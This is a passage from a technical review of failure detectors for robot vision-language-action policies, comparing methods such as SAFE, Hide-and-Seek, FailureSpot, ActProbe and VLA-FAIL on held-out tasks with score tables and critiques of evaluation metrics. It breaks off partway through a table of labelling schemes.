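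Park and colleagues tested the detector with OpenVLA and π0 on LIBERO-10, and with π0.5, a successor to π0, on VLABench, a simulated benchmark of long tasks that require reasoning. They also ran π0.5 on a real xArm 6 robot arm with two groups of tasks, CUBE and KITCHEN. In each case they held out some tasks and chose the detector's settings on the others. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, averaged over false-alarm targets of 15%, 20% and 25%.

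On LIBERO-10, Hide-and-Seek scored 83.4% on unseen tasks with OpenVLA and 89.2% with π0, compared with 77.5% and 80.1% for SAFE-MLP. It led by only 2.9 and 1.5 points on seen tasks, so much of its advantage on unseen tasks came from a smaller drop in score. On VLABench, Hide-and-Seek led SAFE-MLP by 7.2 points on unseen tasks, but its score dropped almost as much from seen to unseen tasks (14.3 points, against 14.7 for SAFE-MLP). Cosine distance scored 70.4% on the unseen VLABench tasks, close to Hide-and-Seek's 71.3%, but only 53.5% on the seen ones, so the VLABench figures are probably noisy.

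In tests on a real xArm robot, SAFE-MLP fell from 99.2% on seen CUBE tasks to 79.7% on unseen ones, while Hide-and-Seek fell only from 96.6% to 91.4%. On unseen KITCHEN tasks, Hide-and-Seek reached 97.2% and SAFE-MLP 87.8%. SAFE-MLP did better on the xArm than SAFE did on the Franka arm, so the xArm tasks were probably easier for any detector than Gu and colleagues' 13. Hide-and-Seek's high scores therefore don't show that failure detection on real robots is solved.

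### Where the gain comes from

Park and colleagues credit their gain to dropping uniform labels, which give every step the label of the whole rollout. They trained an otherwise identical detector with uniform labels, and its balanced accuracy, averaged over seen and unseen tasks, was 19.4 points lower with OpenVLA, at about 65%, and 18.6 points lower with π0, at about 70%. SAFE-MLP also uses uniform labels but scored about 80% and 84% by the same average, so the comparison exaggerates how much uniform labels lower accuracy.

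The gain seems to need both the new loss and a network with memory. When Park and colleagues replaced their LSTM with an MLP that processes one window at a time, the average fell to 76.5% with OpenVLA and 74.3% with π0, below SAFE-MLP in both cases. A GRU and a small transformer, which like the LSTM take earlier steps into account, did much better than the MLP. SAFE-LSTM, which has memory but uses uniform labels, scored even lower than their MLP with OpenVLA.

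### Paying for a few labels

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) makes the same criticism of SAFE's labels and addresses it by having people mark the failure in a small number of rollouts. Its detector uses either an MLP or an LSTM to process the policy's internal vectors and is trained in two stages.

The first stage needs no human labels. At each step, a formula computes a rough failure label from three quantities: how much the robot's new plan disagrees with the old one where they overlap, how large the planned actions are, and how large the actions about to be executed are. The detector learns to predict this label from the internal vectors. In the second stage, Ma and colleagues pick the rollouts on which the detector is least certain, with outputs that stay close to 0.5. A person marks every step of those rollouts as normal or failing, and the detector trains further on these labels.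 The labeling budget was 15% of the rollouts, or 23 at most.

The test was harder than SAFE's in one respect, because Ma and colleagues reversed SAFE's split of LIBERO-10, training on three tasks and holding out seven. This gave 90 training rollouts and 350 unseen ones for each policy. The ROC-AUC scores over whole rollouts, in per cent, were as follows.

| Policy | SAFE-MLP, seen / unseen | SAFE-LSTM, seen / unseen | FailureSpot-MLP, seen / unseen | FailureSpot-LSTM, seen / unseen |
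|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 78.4 / 67.7 | 59.5 / 63.2 | 86.2 / 81.8 | 82.6 / 78.6 |
| π0-FAST | 68.3 / 69.5 | 83.1 / 73.4 | 90.8 / 82.6 | 76.3 / 78.3 |
| OpenVLA | 60.4 / 54.5 | 61.9 / 57.2 | 50.6 / 50.3 | 61.4 / 56.1 |

FailureSpot did much better than SAFE with π0 and π0-FAST. With π0-FAST, however, the novelty score LogpZO reached 81.1% on unseen tasks, only 1.5 points below FailureSpot, without step-by-step labels. With OpenVLA, FailureSpot didn't improve on SAFE, and its MLP version was no better than guessing. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare.

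Another reason may be that OpenVLA often freezes when it fails, as both Gu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues observed. The rough label rises with the size of the actions, at least if the formula gives size a positive weight, so a frozen arm would get a low label, as if nothing were wrong. A variant of the method that kept the second stage but used ordinary whole-rollout labels instead of the rough ones supports this suspicion. Its LSTM reached 64.4% on unseen OpenVLA tasks, 7.2 points above SAFE-LSTM.

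With π0, an MLP trained only on the rough labels scored 30.4% on unseen tasks, which means that it usually gave successes higher scores than failures. Reversing its ranking would give 69.6%, so it had learned something related to failure but had it backwards. An MLP trained only on the human labels scored 58.6%. Training on the rough labels first and then on human labels for randomly chosen rollouts gave 75.1%, and choosing the uncertain rollouts instead raised that to 81.8%. A few human labels may have been enough to correct the reversed ranking.

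FailureSpot's stated aim is to recognise failure at each step, and the results on unseen tasks are similar when each step is counted as a separate case. With π0, its MLP version had a ROC-AUC of 90.5%, against 76.6% for SAFE-MLP. With OpenVLA, SAFE-LSTM scored slightly higher than both FailureSpot versions.

### Reading actions and the instruction

Gu and colleagues' Franka results suggested that SAFE's trouble on new tasks comes from the internal vectors it uses, which encode the scene and the objects as well as how the robot is doing. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the vectors with two numbers computed from the policy's planned actions.

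The first number measures disagreement between successive plans, as STAC-Single does. Suppose each action is one number and the policy plans 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The robot executes the first two actions, and the policy then plans 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. For the next two actions, the old plan had 0.4 and 0.4, while the new plan has 0.3 and 0.1. The differences are 0.1 and 0.3, and the mean of their squares is 0.05. Oversized corrections often come before a failure, so the second number measures the size of the whole new plan. It is the square root of the sum of the plan's squared entries, about 0.35 here.

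A small LSTM takes these two numbers and the elapsed time. An MLP then takes the LSTM's output along with the same three inputs, so the detector can respond to a slow drift or a sudden change. A language model turns the instruction into a vector, which is used only to set the LSTM's initial memory. This lets the detector treat large movements as normal for one kind of task and suspicious for another. Training uses SAFE's uniform labels. The whole network has about 24,000 parameters and doesn't need access to the policy's internals.

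Huang and colleagues held out 3 of the 10 LIBERO-10 tasks in tests with π0 and OpenVLA. In tests with π0.5 and GR00T, a policy built for humanoid robots, they held out 7 of 24 short tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark. They mainly measure ROC-AUC over the first quarter of each rollout, so a detector's score depends on catching early signs of failure and doesn't improve if it notices a dropped lid near the end.

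Averaged over the four settings, ActProbe scored 73.8% on unseen tasks and SAFE-MLP scored 64.8%. On seen tasks, ActProbe scored 76.0% and SAFE-MLP 76.5%. From seen to unseen tasks, ActProbe's score therefore fell by about 2 points and SAFE-MLP's by nearly 12. This is the clearest evidence in any of these papers that changing a detector's input can improve transfer to new tasks without improving its score on seen ones.

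STAC-Single, which compares plans and needs no training, averaged 68.3% on unseen tasks in the three settings where it applies, compared with 63.8% for SAFE-MLP and 73.8% for ActProbe. Comparing plans therefore accounts for nearly half of ActProbe's lead over SAFE-MLP in those settings, and the plan's size, the instruction and the learned network account for the rest.

The instruction mattered a great deal. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a separate ActProbe on each of five RoboCasa categories, such as opening doors or making coffee, and changed the instruction at test time. The averages over the five categories are below.

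| Detector and instruction | ROC-AUC, first quarter |
|---|---|
| ActProbe, correct instruction | 76.8 |
| ActProbe, no instruction | 67.3 |
| ActProbe, instruction from another category | 56.8 |
| SAFE-MLP | 65.7 |

Without the instruction, ActProbe was barely better than SAFE-MLP. With an instruction from the wrong category, it was 9 points worse, and for the coffee tasks it dropped to 40.0%. The held-out tasks in the main experiment came from the same benchmark as the training tasks, so their instructions were presumably fairly similar. A user whose instruction is unlike any in training may see less benefit, or even some harm.

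The detectors did much worse in a small test on a real robot than in simulation. Huang and colleagues put a GR00T policy trained in RoboCasa on a Unitree humanoid and recorded 12 attempts each at picking up a yellow pear and a milk carton. The detectors had not been trained or calibrated on real rollouts. ActProbe was correct on 11 of the 24 attempts, SAFE-MLP on 5 and STAC-Single on 1. ActProbe beat the other two, but it did worse than the better of two trivial detectors, one that always raises an alarm and one that never does. Exactly one of those is correct on each attempt, so the better one is correct on at least 12 of the 24. Huang and colleagues still present the test as successful transfer.

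### Changing the scene instead of the task

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) keeps SAFE's detector but changes its data. It adds contrast sets, which are new rollouts under slightly altered conditions, to the training set, the calibration set or both. The tasks themselves mostly stay the same.

Rajaprakash and colleagues report no separate score for SAFECAST on unseen tasks. In simulation, the contrast sets start from LIBERO-Spatial, a suite in which the robot picks up a black bowl from various places and puts it on a plate. Some rollouts add distracting objects that don't get in the way, and others reword the instruction without changing its meaning. On a real Franka arm, the contrast sets add clutter, different backgrounds and rewordings such as "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". Only 2 training rollouts and 8 calibration rollouts on the arm involved novel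 objects or tasks. The evaluation rollouts on the arm included some new tasks, mixed with new lighting, clutter and starting positions.

The later detector does better than SAFE when the scene changes. Its ROC-AUC was 44.7% against SAFE's 32.7% for π0 in simulation, and 66.6% against 55.0% for π0-FAST on the real arm. This ROC-AUC is the area under only the part of the curve traced by false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%, so scores below 50% don't necessarily mean worse than guessing. Calculated this way, a detector that always raises an alarm scores 0% instead of the usual 50%. The largest gain, from 59.4% to 80.1% for OpenVLA, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

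The paper's other measure is F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. For π0 on the real arm, SAFE scored 40.9% and full SAFECAST scored 54.1%. Both missed many failures and scored lower than a detector that always raised an alarm, which would have scored 73.2% because more than half of the rollouts failed.

In an experiment closer to a change of task, Rajaprakash and colleagues trained the detector only on the simulated bowl tasks, then calibrated it on real contrast-set rollouts. On the real arm, it reached an F1 of 52.3%, against 47.8% for a detector trained on the small real data set. Training on simulated bowls therefore helped with real cubes and markers, but the real tasks don't count as held-out because the calibration used real rollouts.

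The detector generally did worse when Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled a wider range of changes than when they used only distracting objects and rewordings.

### Vision-language models as judges

Another approach is to give the camera images to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, and ask it whether the robot is failing. In principle this should suit new tasks, because the model can process the instruction and can already recognize things like a lid on a pot. AHA (Duan et al., 2024) detects and explains manipulation failures this way. I-FailSense and FailSafe followed in 2025. None of the four papers above compares its detector with any of these three, so their accuracy cannot be compared with SAFE's on the same unseen tasks.

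Park and colleagues tested a general-purpose model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, as a failure detector on LIBERO-10 with OpenVLA. At each step, the model labeled the rollout a success or failure based on the frames so far, and a single failure label counted as an alarm. Its balanced accuracy, averaged over seen and unseen tasks, was 71.2%, compared with 84.3% for Hide-and-Seek, 79.9% for SAFE-MLP and 67.8% for SAFE-LSTM.

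That is a respectable result for a model that learned nothing from the robot's rollouts, and the judge beat one version of SAFE. The alarm rule also put the judge at a disadvantage. Occasional mistakes on single steps add up over a rollout, and the judge, unlike the other detectors, had no threshold calibrated on successes to limit them. A calibrated judge or a larger model might do considerably better.

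Speed is the harder problem. The judge took 2.3 seconds per step on one graphics card, compared with a thousandth of a second for Hide-and-Seek. A hundred steps would take nearly four minutes, so a robot could run such a judge only occasionally. Ma and colleagues also point out that models that rely on camera images can generally recognise a failure only once its effects are visible.

### The reported gains over SAFE

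The table lists each comparison on unseen tasks, in per cent. SAFE's figures are for whichever of its two original versions did better on these tasks, and FailureSpot's are for its better version. "Early ROC-AUC" covers the first quarter of the rollout.

| Detector | Policy and test | Held-out tasks | Measure | SAFE, seen / unseen | New detector, seen / unseen | Gain on unseen (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
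| Hide-and-Seek | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | a subset | Balanced accuracy | 82.3 / 77.5 | 85.2 / 83.4 | +5.9 |
| Hide-and-Seek | π0, LIBERO-10 | a subset | Balanced accuracy | 87.0 / 80.1 | 88.5 / 89.2 | +9.1 |
| Hide-and-Seek | π0.5, VLABench | a subset | Balanced accuracy | 78.8 / 64.1 | 85.6 / 71.3 | +7.2 |
| Hide-and-Seek | π0.5, real xArm, CUBE | a subset | Balanced accuracy | 99.2 / 79.7 | 96.6 / 91.4 | +11.7 |
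| Hide-and-Seek | π0.5, real xArm, KITCHEN | a subset | Balanced accuracy | 78.4 / 87.8 | 96.8 / 97.2 | +9.4 |
| ActProbe | π0, LIBERO-10 | 3 of 10 | Early ROC-AUC | 78.2 / 59.2 | 80.1 / 71.4 | +12.2 |
| ActProbe | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 3 of 10 | Early ROC-AUC | 80.9 / 67.9 | 76.3 / 73.8 | +5.9 |
| ActProbe | GR00T, RoboCasa | 7 of 24 | Early ROC-AUC | 74.2 / 61.5 | 77.4 / 76.3 | +14.8 |
| ActProbe | π0.5, RoboCasa | 7 of 24 | Early ROC-AUC | 74.9 / 73.1 | 70.0 / 73.8 | +0.7 |
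| FailureSpot | π0, LIBERO-10 | 7 of 10 | ROC-AUC | 78.4 / 67.7 | 86.2 / 81.8 | +14.1 |
| FailureSpot | π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 7 of 10 | ROC-AUC | 83.1 / 73.4 | 90.8 / 82.6 | +9.2 |
| FailureSpot | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 7 of 10 | ROC-AUC | 61.9 / 57.2 | 61.4 / 56.1 | −1.1 |
| SAFECAST | π0, π0-FAST, OpenVLA | no separate test | – | – | – | none reported |
| Qwen3-VL judge | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | seen and unseen averaged | Balanced accuracy | 79.9 | 71.2 | −8.7 |

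The last column is not a reliable way to rank the detectors, because scores differ between papers even when the detector, policy and task suite have the same names. With π0 on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, SAFE-MLP scored 73.3% in Gu and colleagues' paper, 80.1% in the Hide-and-Seek paper, 58.9% in the ActProbe paper and 67.7% in the FailureSpot paper.

Part of that spread comes from the different measures used. ROC-AUC tends to be lower when computed on only the first quarter of a rollout, because the detector has less information. Balanced accuracy can also change a lot with the kind of threshold. With π0, Hide-and-Seek scored 89.2% on unseen tasks with a threshold that changes over the rollout and 70.3% with a constant one, a difference twice as large as its lead over SAFE.

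The splits between training and held-out tasks differ too. FailureSpot held out seven tasks, so SAFE had only three to train on, which probably explains some of its low scores there. SAFE-MLP scored 54.5% with OpenVLA, compared with 73.5% in Gu and colleagues' test. A large gain over SAFE in that setting may mean that FailureSpot works well with few training tasks, but it doesn't show that FailureSpot would do better after training on seven.

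The papers also set SAFE up differently. Park and colleagues tuned it by the same procedure as their own detector, while Huang and colleagues used the default settings from its released code. Hide-and-Seek's lead with π0 also depends on the version of SAFE, at 9.1 points over SAFE-MLP and 28.3 over SAFE-LSTM.

Ma and colleagues also tested ActProbe on their own split. On unseen tasks, it scored 69.5% with π0, 1.8 points above SAFE-MLP, and 58.5% with OpenVLA, 1.3 points above SAFE-LSTM. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, its lead was 12.2 points with π0 and 5.9 with OpenVLA.

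## Do detectors built without examples of failure carry over better?

Some do, but leaving failures out of the training data isn't enough by itself. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares several detectors that learn only from successes. The paper's own detector, which estimates how much of the task remains, had a ROC-AUC of 90.0% on unseen simulated tasks and 90.9% when trained on all the tasks. Three detectors that look for unfamiliar inputs fell from 87–90% to 63–67%. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents another detector built without examples of failure, which does well when the scene changes but was not tested on a new task.

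### The argument and its weak point

If most of the failed rollouts that SAFE trains on show an arm flailing, it may miss an arm that freezes. A detector trained without failures can't overfit to particular kinds of failure. It is also easier to build, because failures take time to collect and can be dangerous, while anyone who fine-tunes a policy already has successful demonstrations.

However, a detector built without examples of failure usually still learns what normal looks like from successes on seen tasks, and it can overfit to those successes. It may then flag every new task as a failure. In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues object to novelty detectors for this reason.

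These experiments don't settle whether detectors built without examples of failure carry over better. The novelty methods tested also learned from failures, and STAC-Single, which performed well on unseen tasks in simulation, doesn't measure novelty.

### How VLA-FAIL works

VLA-FAIL uses one score for novelty and another for consistency. The novelty score, last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD), compares the policy's current internal vectors with the ones it produces on its own fine-tuning data. Seligmann and colleagues used two policies, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, that start each plan from random noise. The noise alone would make the vectors vary, so LLMD always uses the same noise sample. One pass through the network then gives a vector *f*ₛ for each position *s* in the plan. From the fine-tuning data, Seligmann and colleagues compute the mean *μ*ₛ and the covariance matrix *Σ*ₛ at each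 position. The score is

LLMD = max over *s* of (*f*ₛ − *μ*ₛ)ᵀ (*Σ*ₛ + *λI*)⁻¹ (*f*ₛ − *μ*ₛ),

where *λ* is a tiny constant that ensures the matrix has an inverse. Suppose a vector has two unrelated components, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A deviation of 2 in the first adds 4 to the score, and a deviation of only 0.5 in the second adds 25.

The consistency score, action chunk consistency (ACC), compares overlapping plans, as STAC-Single does, but takes the robot's speed into account. If each plan has *H* actions and the robot executes *R* of them, the overlap is *H* − *R* actions long. The raw score is

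*c*ₜ = 1 / (*D*(*H* − *R*)) × Σ |*old*(*R* + *i*, *d*) − *new*(*i*, *d*)| / *v*(*d*),

summed over the overlapping actions *i* and the *D* = 3 coordinates *d* of the gripper's position. The divisor *v*(*d*) is the range that coordinate *d* covers in the overlapping part of the new plan, with a minimum so that a nearly stationary arm doesn't produce huge scores. For example, suppose the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 cm along one axis and the new plan puts it at 10, 11 and 12 cm. The mean difference is 1 cm and the range is 2 cm, so that axis contributes 0.5. In a fast movement covering 20 cm, the same difference would contribute 0.05.

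Policies sometimes change their plans during successful rollouts too, so Seligmann and colleagues smooth the raw score:

ACCₜ = 0.9 × ACCₜ₋₁ + 0.1 × *c*ₜ.

After a run of zeros, one raw score of 0.5 raises ACC to only 0.05, but ten in a row raise it to 0.33.

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when ACCₜ ≥ *τ*_ACC or LLMDₜ ≥ *τ*_LLMD, with both thresholds set from successful rollouts. It catches every failure that either half catches, but it also has the false alarms of both. If each half had a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate could be from 5% to 10%. The detector adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

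### VLA-FAIL in changed scenes

Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six real-world tasks, including stacking two Jenga blocks and a long task in a toy kitchen. Some rollouts used ordinary starting layouts. In others, they moved objects further than in the demonstrations, changed colours or sizes, or added distractions. They sometimes replaced the carrot in the kitchen task with another object. Every rollout ran to its time limit.

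The simulated test, LIBERO-Plus, takes the tasks of LIBERO and adds perturbations. It gave about 9,600 rollouts per policy.

The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, in per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, and the area is its average over all possible detection rates. Random guessing would score roughly the failure rate. Each cell gives the figure for π0.5 first and X-VLA second. The two average failure rates and the real-task averages were calculated from the rounded figures for each task.

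| Test | Failure rate | LLMD | ACC | VLA-FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 44 / 54 | 73 / 83 | 95 / 92 | 81 / 86 |
| Drawer | 28 / 29 | 69 / 90 | 62 / 83 | 68 / 91 |
| Cups | 31 / 47 | 58 / 78 | 60 / 97 | 63 / 93 |
| Kitchen | 53 / 45 | 62 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 74 / 100 |
| Stack T | 68 / 79 | 95 / 97 | 95 / 98 | 96 / 98 |
| Mixer | 36 / 66 | 77 / 98 | 85 / 97 | 79 / 97 |
| Average, real tasks | 43 / 53 | 72 / 91 | 83 / 95 | 77 / 94 |
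| Average, LIBERO-Plus | 17 / 36 | 64 / 87 | 75 / 96 | 72 / 94 |

All three scores are well above chance on average. By this measure, ACC alone did better on average than the combination, both on the real tasks and in simulation, although Seligmann and colleagues argue that only the combination is reliable across tasks. The difference was largest for π0.5 in the kitchen, where adding LLMD to ACC lowered the score from 99% to 74%. LLMD's result there also depended heavily on which noise sample the researchers fixed. The main reason to keep LLMD is that it tends to raise alarms earlier.

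The two halves catch different failures. ACC works best when the arm makes fast, jerky movements, as it often did with the blocks, in the kitchen and in LIBERO-Plus. LLMD is better when the policy keeps repeating the same attempt or falls back on a default movement that doesn't suit the scene. In those cases, successive plans can match perfectly even though the robot is making no progress.

ACC's scores also vary less than STAC's, even though STAC used 32 sampled plans per step. On LIBERO-Plus, STAC scored nearly 100% with X-VLA and 45% with π0.5. On the real tasks, it scored about 48% with X-VLA and 78% with π0.5.

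The policies were fine-tuned on all of the real test tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each. For LIBERO-Plus, the paper's main text describes official checkpoints fine-tuned on LIBERO, while an appendix describes fine-tuning on LIBERO-Plus's own training data. In either case the policies had trained on the tasks, and if the appendix is right, they may also have trained on some of the perturbations.

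### How unreliable novelty is, even in a familiar task

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) ran a similar test with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, which changes objects' positions, their appearance or the surroundings while keeping the task's meaning. It fitted novelty detectors to 50 successful rollouts per suite in the original scenes, then tested them on 12 changed suites of 500 rollouts each.

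The novelty detectors' performance varied widely. RND's ROC-AUC ranged from 54.2% to 96.8% and averaged 73.6%. PCA-KMeans, which measures the distance to the nearest cluster of familiar vectors, ranged from 36.2% to 94.8%. At 36.2%, successes were usually farther from the nearest cluster than failures were.

Scores computed from planned actions did better on average. The score based on the variance of several sampled plans averaged 81.4%, and ACE, which measures how widely the sampled gripper positions scatter, averaged 84.3%. Lee and Har's own method, which averaged 86.6%, makes four copies of the policy with small random changes to the weights and measures how much their plans differ from the original's. The method needs no training, but Lee and Har used some failed rollouts to choose the size of the changes.

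The ranking changed on a real robot arm, where RND scored 94.8% and Lee and Har's method scored 86.2%. The only task was putting a cup in a box, and the only deliberate change was from a green cup to a black one. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may track failure more closely when a robot has just one task, which would also explain why novelty detectors looked better in earlier single-task studies.

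### Measuring progress instead

Progress Probes is a detector for π0.5 that estimates the share of the task still to be done. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained it on 300 successful demonstrations, 50 for each of six VLABench tasks. Each step's label is the fraction of the demonstration that remains, so step 50 of a 200-step demonstration gets 0.75. Training therefore needs no failed rollouts or failure labels. The probe is a weighted sum of the policy's internal activations plus a constant.

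The failure score compares the probe's estimate with a schedule:

*s*ₜ = estimated share remaining − (1 − *t*/*μ*),

where *μ* is the average length of the successful demonstrations. If *μ* is 200 steps, half the task should remain at step 100. If the robot has dropped the lid and the probe's estimate is still 0.8, the score is 0.3. If the estimate hasn't changed by step 150, the score is 0.55. A robot that is ahead of schedule gets a negative score and no alarm.

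Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the detectors on 600 simulated rollouts, 100 per task, half of them failures. For the unseen-task scores, they trained the detectors on three tasks and tested them on the other three, in all 20 possible splits. The episode score is the ROC-AUC for whole rollouts. For the state score, each step is a separate case, and every step after an annotator's failure mark counts as a failure. LogpO is a probability model like LogpZO, but here it used general image features instead of the policy's activations. All scores are percentages.

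| Detector | Failures in training | Episode, all tasks | Episode, unseen | State, all tasks | State, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | no | 90.9 | 90.0 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| SAFE-MLP | yes | 93.0 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 86.6 |
| SAFE-LSTM | yes | 92.3 | 85.9 | 85.1 | 80.3 |
| LogpZO | no | 90.4 | 63.4 | 88.8 | 57.1 |
| LogpO | no | 88.1 | 66.7 | 85.7 | 65.6 |
| RND | no | 87.4 | 66.1 | 85.0 | 55.7 |
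| ACE | no | 79.3 | 84.3 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| STAC | no | 47.7 | 48.2 | 44.2 | 43.4 |

Each of the three novelty detectors lost more than 21 points when measured by episode, far more than either version of SAFE. This is what we would expect if Gu and colleagues' objection is right.

The progress probe avoided that loss, but it didn't clearly beat SAFE. On unseen tasks it matched SAFE-MLP when scored by episode and was 7.2 points behind when scored by state. Its main advantage is that it didn't need the 300 failed rollouts that SAFE used. It probably did worse by state because its output rises slowly after a failure. If *μ* is 200 and the estimate stays fixed after a drop, the output rises by only 0.1 over the next 20 steps, so many steps just after the failure still look normal.

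The probe's loss of 0.9 points may also understate how much worse it does on unseen tasks. ACE learns almost nothing from rollouts, yet its episode score rose by 5 points in the unseen test. The two columns therefore aren't strictly comparable, perhaps because each unseen test ranks rollouts from only three tasks against one another.

Elapsed time may also contribute to the probe's success, because the score rises with every step if the estimate stays the same. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't describe cutting the rollouts to equal lengths, as Gu and colleagues did for LIBERO, and they don't compare the probe with a simple step counter. But time can't fully explain the result, because they also trained the same kind of probe on activations from Robometer, a vision-language model that judges progress from robot videos, and it scored only 61% with the same schedule in the formula, compared with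 93% for the π0.5 probe.

The schedule could also produce misleading scores on a new task of unusual length. If *μ* is 200 and the new task normally takes 300 steps, a perfect probe on a flawless rollout would finish with a score of 0.5. Using the new task's usual length could correct this, but finding that length would require successful rollouts of the task.

On a real Franka arm, the probe had a state ROC-AUC of 81% on unseen tasks, compared with 69% for LogpZO and 60% for SAFE-MLP. That is encouraging after SAFE's poor results on Gu and colleagues' Franka, but the test had only 20 rollouts for each of six tasks. The probe supposedly did slightly worse, at 78%, when it had trained on all six. This is probably due to an odd result on pouring coffee beans, where it scored 26% with that task in its training data and 84% without it. The other five tasks average 81% with the task in the training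 data and 80% without it.

In both experiments, the policy had trained on all the tasks that were new to the detectors, with 500 demonstrations of each in simulation and 60 on the arm.

### What to expect from VLA-FAIL on a new task

LLMD's good results in changed scenes are weak evidence of how it would do on changed tasks. Seligmann and colleagues tried LogpZO in place of the Mahalanobis distance, using the same internal vectors, and it did about as well on the real tasks. With π0.5, LogpZO averaged 76% and LLMD 72%. But LogpZO lost 27 points on Bhardwaj and colleagues' unseen tasks, and LLMD could easily lose a similar amount.

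LLMD does have one practical advantage. It learns what is normal from all of the policy's fine-tuning data, so it covers every task in that data without extra work. That would have included Bhardwaj and colleagues' unseen tasks. LLMD would have the problem of unseen tasks only when a user typed an instruction that the policy itself had never trained on.

ACC's performance has less reason to drop on new tasks, because its threshold is the only part learned from particular tasks. But nobody has measured ACC on held-out tasks, and a detector can be useless even if its performance doesn't drop, as STAC's 48% shows.

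Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that both halves of VLA-FAIL can miss a policy that confidently ignores its instruction, since the policy's internal vectors and plans may both look normal. This could matter more on a new task, where the policy may smoothly carry out a familiar task instead of the one the user asked for.

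## Do alarms on unseen tasks come before the failure?

Podolinsky and colleagues tested detectors on kinds of simulated tasks that the detectors had not been trained on. The best detector caught about 39% of failures at or before the moment they began, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Raising alarms at random on the first step would have caught 20%. On unseen tasks with a real robot, the same detector caught about 26% in time, which is little better than random.

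### Late alarms can earn full credit

ROC-AUC over a whole rollout doesn't measure when the alarm comes. Suppose the robot drops the lid at step 200 of a 400-step rollout. If one detector's score peaks at 0.9 at step 150 and another's peaks at 0.9 at step 390, both get the same credit, even though the second peak comes 190 steps after the drop. SAFE-MLP's score is a running total, so it always peaks at the last step counted.

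Average detection time reflects timing, but a detector can do well on it by raising an alarm on nearly every run. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested Diff-DAgger, which uses the policy's own training objective to measure uncertainty, with π0 on LIBERO-10. Diff-DAgger's average detection time was only 0.163, but the paper's other figures imply that it raised alarms on about 99% of failures and 93% of successes.

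*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines accuracy and timing in one measure. A failure caught at step *t* of a rollout with *T* steps scores 1 − *t*/*T*, and a missed failure scores 0. If the robot drops a lid at step 200 of 400 and the alarm comes at step 240, the score is 0.4. If it drops the lid at step 360 and the alarm comes at step 320, the score is 0.2, even though only the second alarm could have prevented the drop.

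To judge whether an alarm came in time, researchers need to know when each failure began. *PREFAIL* (2026), which studies lifting and placing, sets a deadline for each failure, the last moment at which an intervention would still help. An alarm after the deadline counts as a false positive, as does an alarm during a successful attempt. The paper's timeliness ratio also gives better scores to alarms close to the deadline, because stopping the robot much sooner wastes work.

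### SAFE's alarms and human marks

For *SAFE*, human annotators marked when each failure happened or when they would have taken over. Gu and colleagues compared the average of these times with the detectors' average detection time on unseen simulated tasks. They concluded that SAFE can detect failures accurately and early in a rollout, "potentially before the failure happens".

The averages can't show whether each alarm came before its failure. Suppose one failure begins at 0.2 of the rollout and its alarm comes at 0.4, while another begins at 0.8 and its alarm comes at 0.5. The average alarm (0.45) comes before the average failure (0.50), but the first alarm is late.

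Gu and colleagues also plotted individual rollouts from one run, with a 15% false-alarm target. With π0 and π0-FAST, SAFE-MLP often raised its alarm before the point where human annotators had marked the failure, in some cases on the first step. Some of these alarms look earlier than they were because of how the annotators timed failures. If the robot froze or kept missing its grasp, they marked the failure a few seconds after it got stuck or after several attempts, so an alarm on the second missed grasp could count as a prediction. If a rollout looked fine but ran out of time, they marked its last step, so an alarm at any earlier step came before the mark.

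The examples from the real Franka arm are less encouraging. Gu and colleagues illustrate two failed rollouts, and SAFE raised the alarm after the policy had frozen in one and after the object had slipped out of the gripper in the other.

Ma and colleagues compared averages in the same way on their seven unseen LIBERO-10 tasks. At the setting with the best balanced accuracy, FailureSpot's average alarm came before the average failure onset. They placed the onset at the first clear deviation from the task, which is stricter than Gu and colleagues' standard when a robot gets stuck. But they calculated balanced accuracy over single steps and counted an alarm before the onset as a mistake, so a detector scores better for locating the failure than for predicting it.

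### VLA-TuG and its labels

Podolinsky and colleagues check each failed rollout separately and count an alarm as early only if it comes at or before the moment the failure begins. They designed their detector, VLA-TuG, for this test. It takes internal vectors from a middle layer of the policy, either π0.5 or GR00T. At each planning step, it averages the vectors for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction separately, then joins the three averages into one list of 6,144 numbers.

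An LSTM with a memory of 256 numbers processes these lists in order. A small network, or head, turns the memory into a failure score between 0 and 1. A second head predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp or the wrong object, and a third matches the memory to short descriptions of what the robot is doing. The two extra heads don't seem to improve detection. The detection score on new kinds of task was 39.0% with them and 43.6% without them, a difference within the variation between runs.

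VLA-TuG differs from SAFE mainly in how it labels failed rollouts. Podolinsky and colleagues compared four labellings, which all mark every step of a successful rollout as normal. The table shows how each would label a 20-second rollout in which the robot drops the lid at 12 seconds. Two of the labellings use a window of about 2.4 seconds before the onset of failure.

| Labelling | 0 to 9.6 s | 9.6 to 12 s | 12 to 20 s |
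|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset (VLA-TuG) | failure | failure | ignored |
| Onset | normal | failure | ignored |
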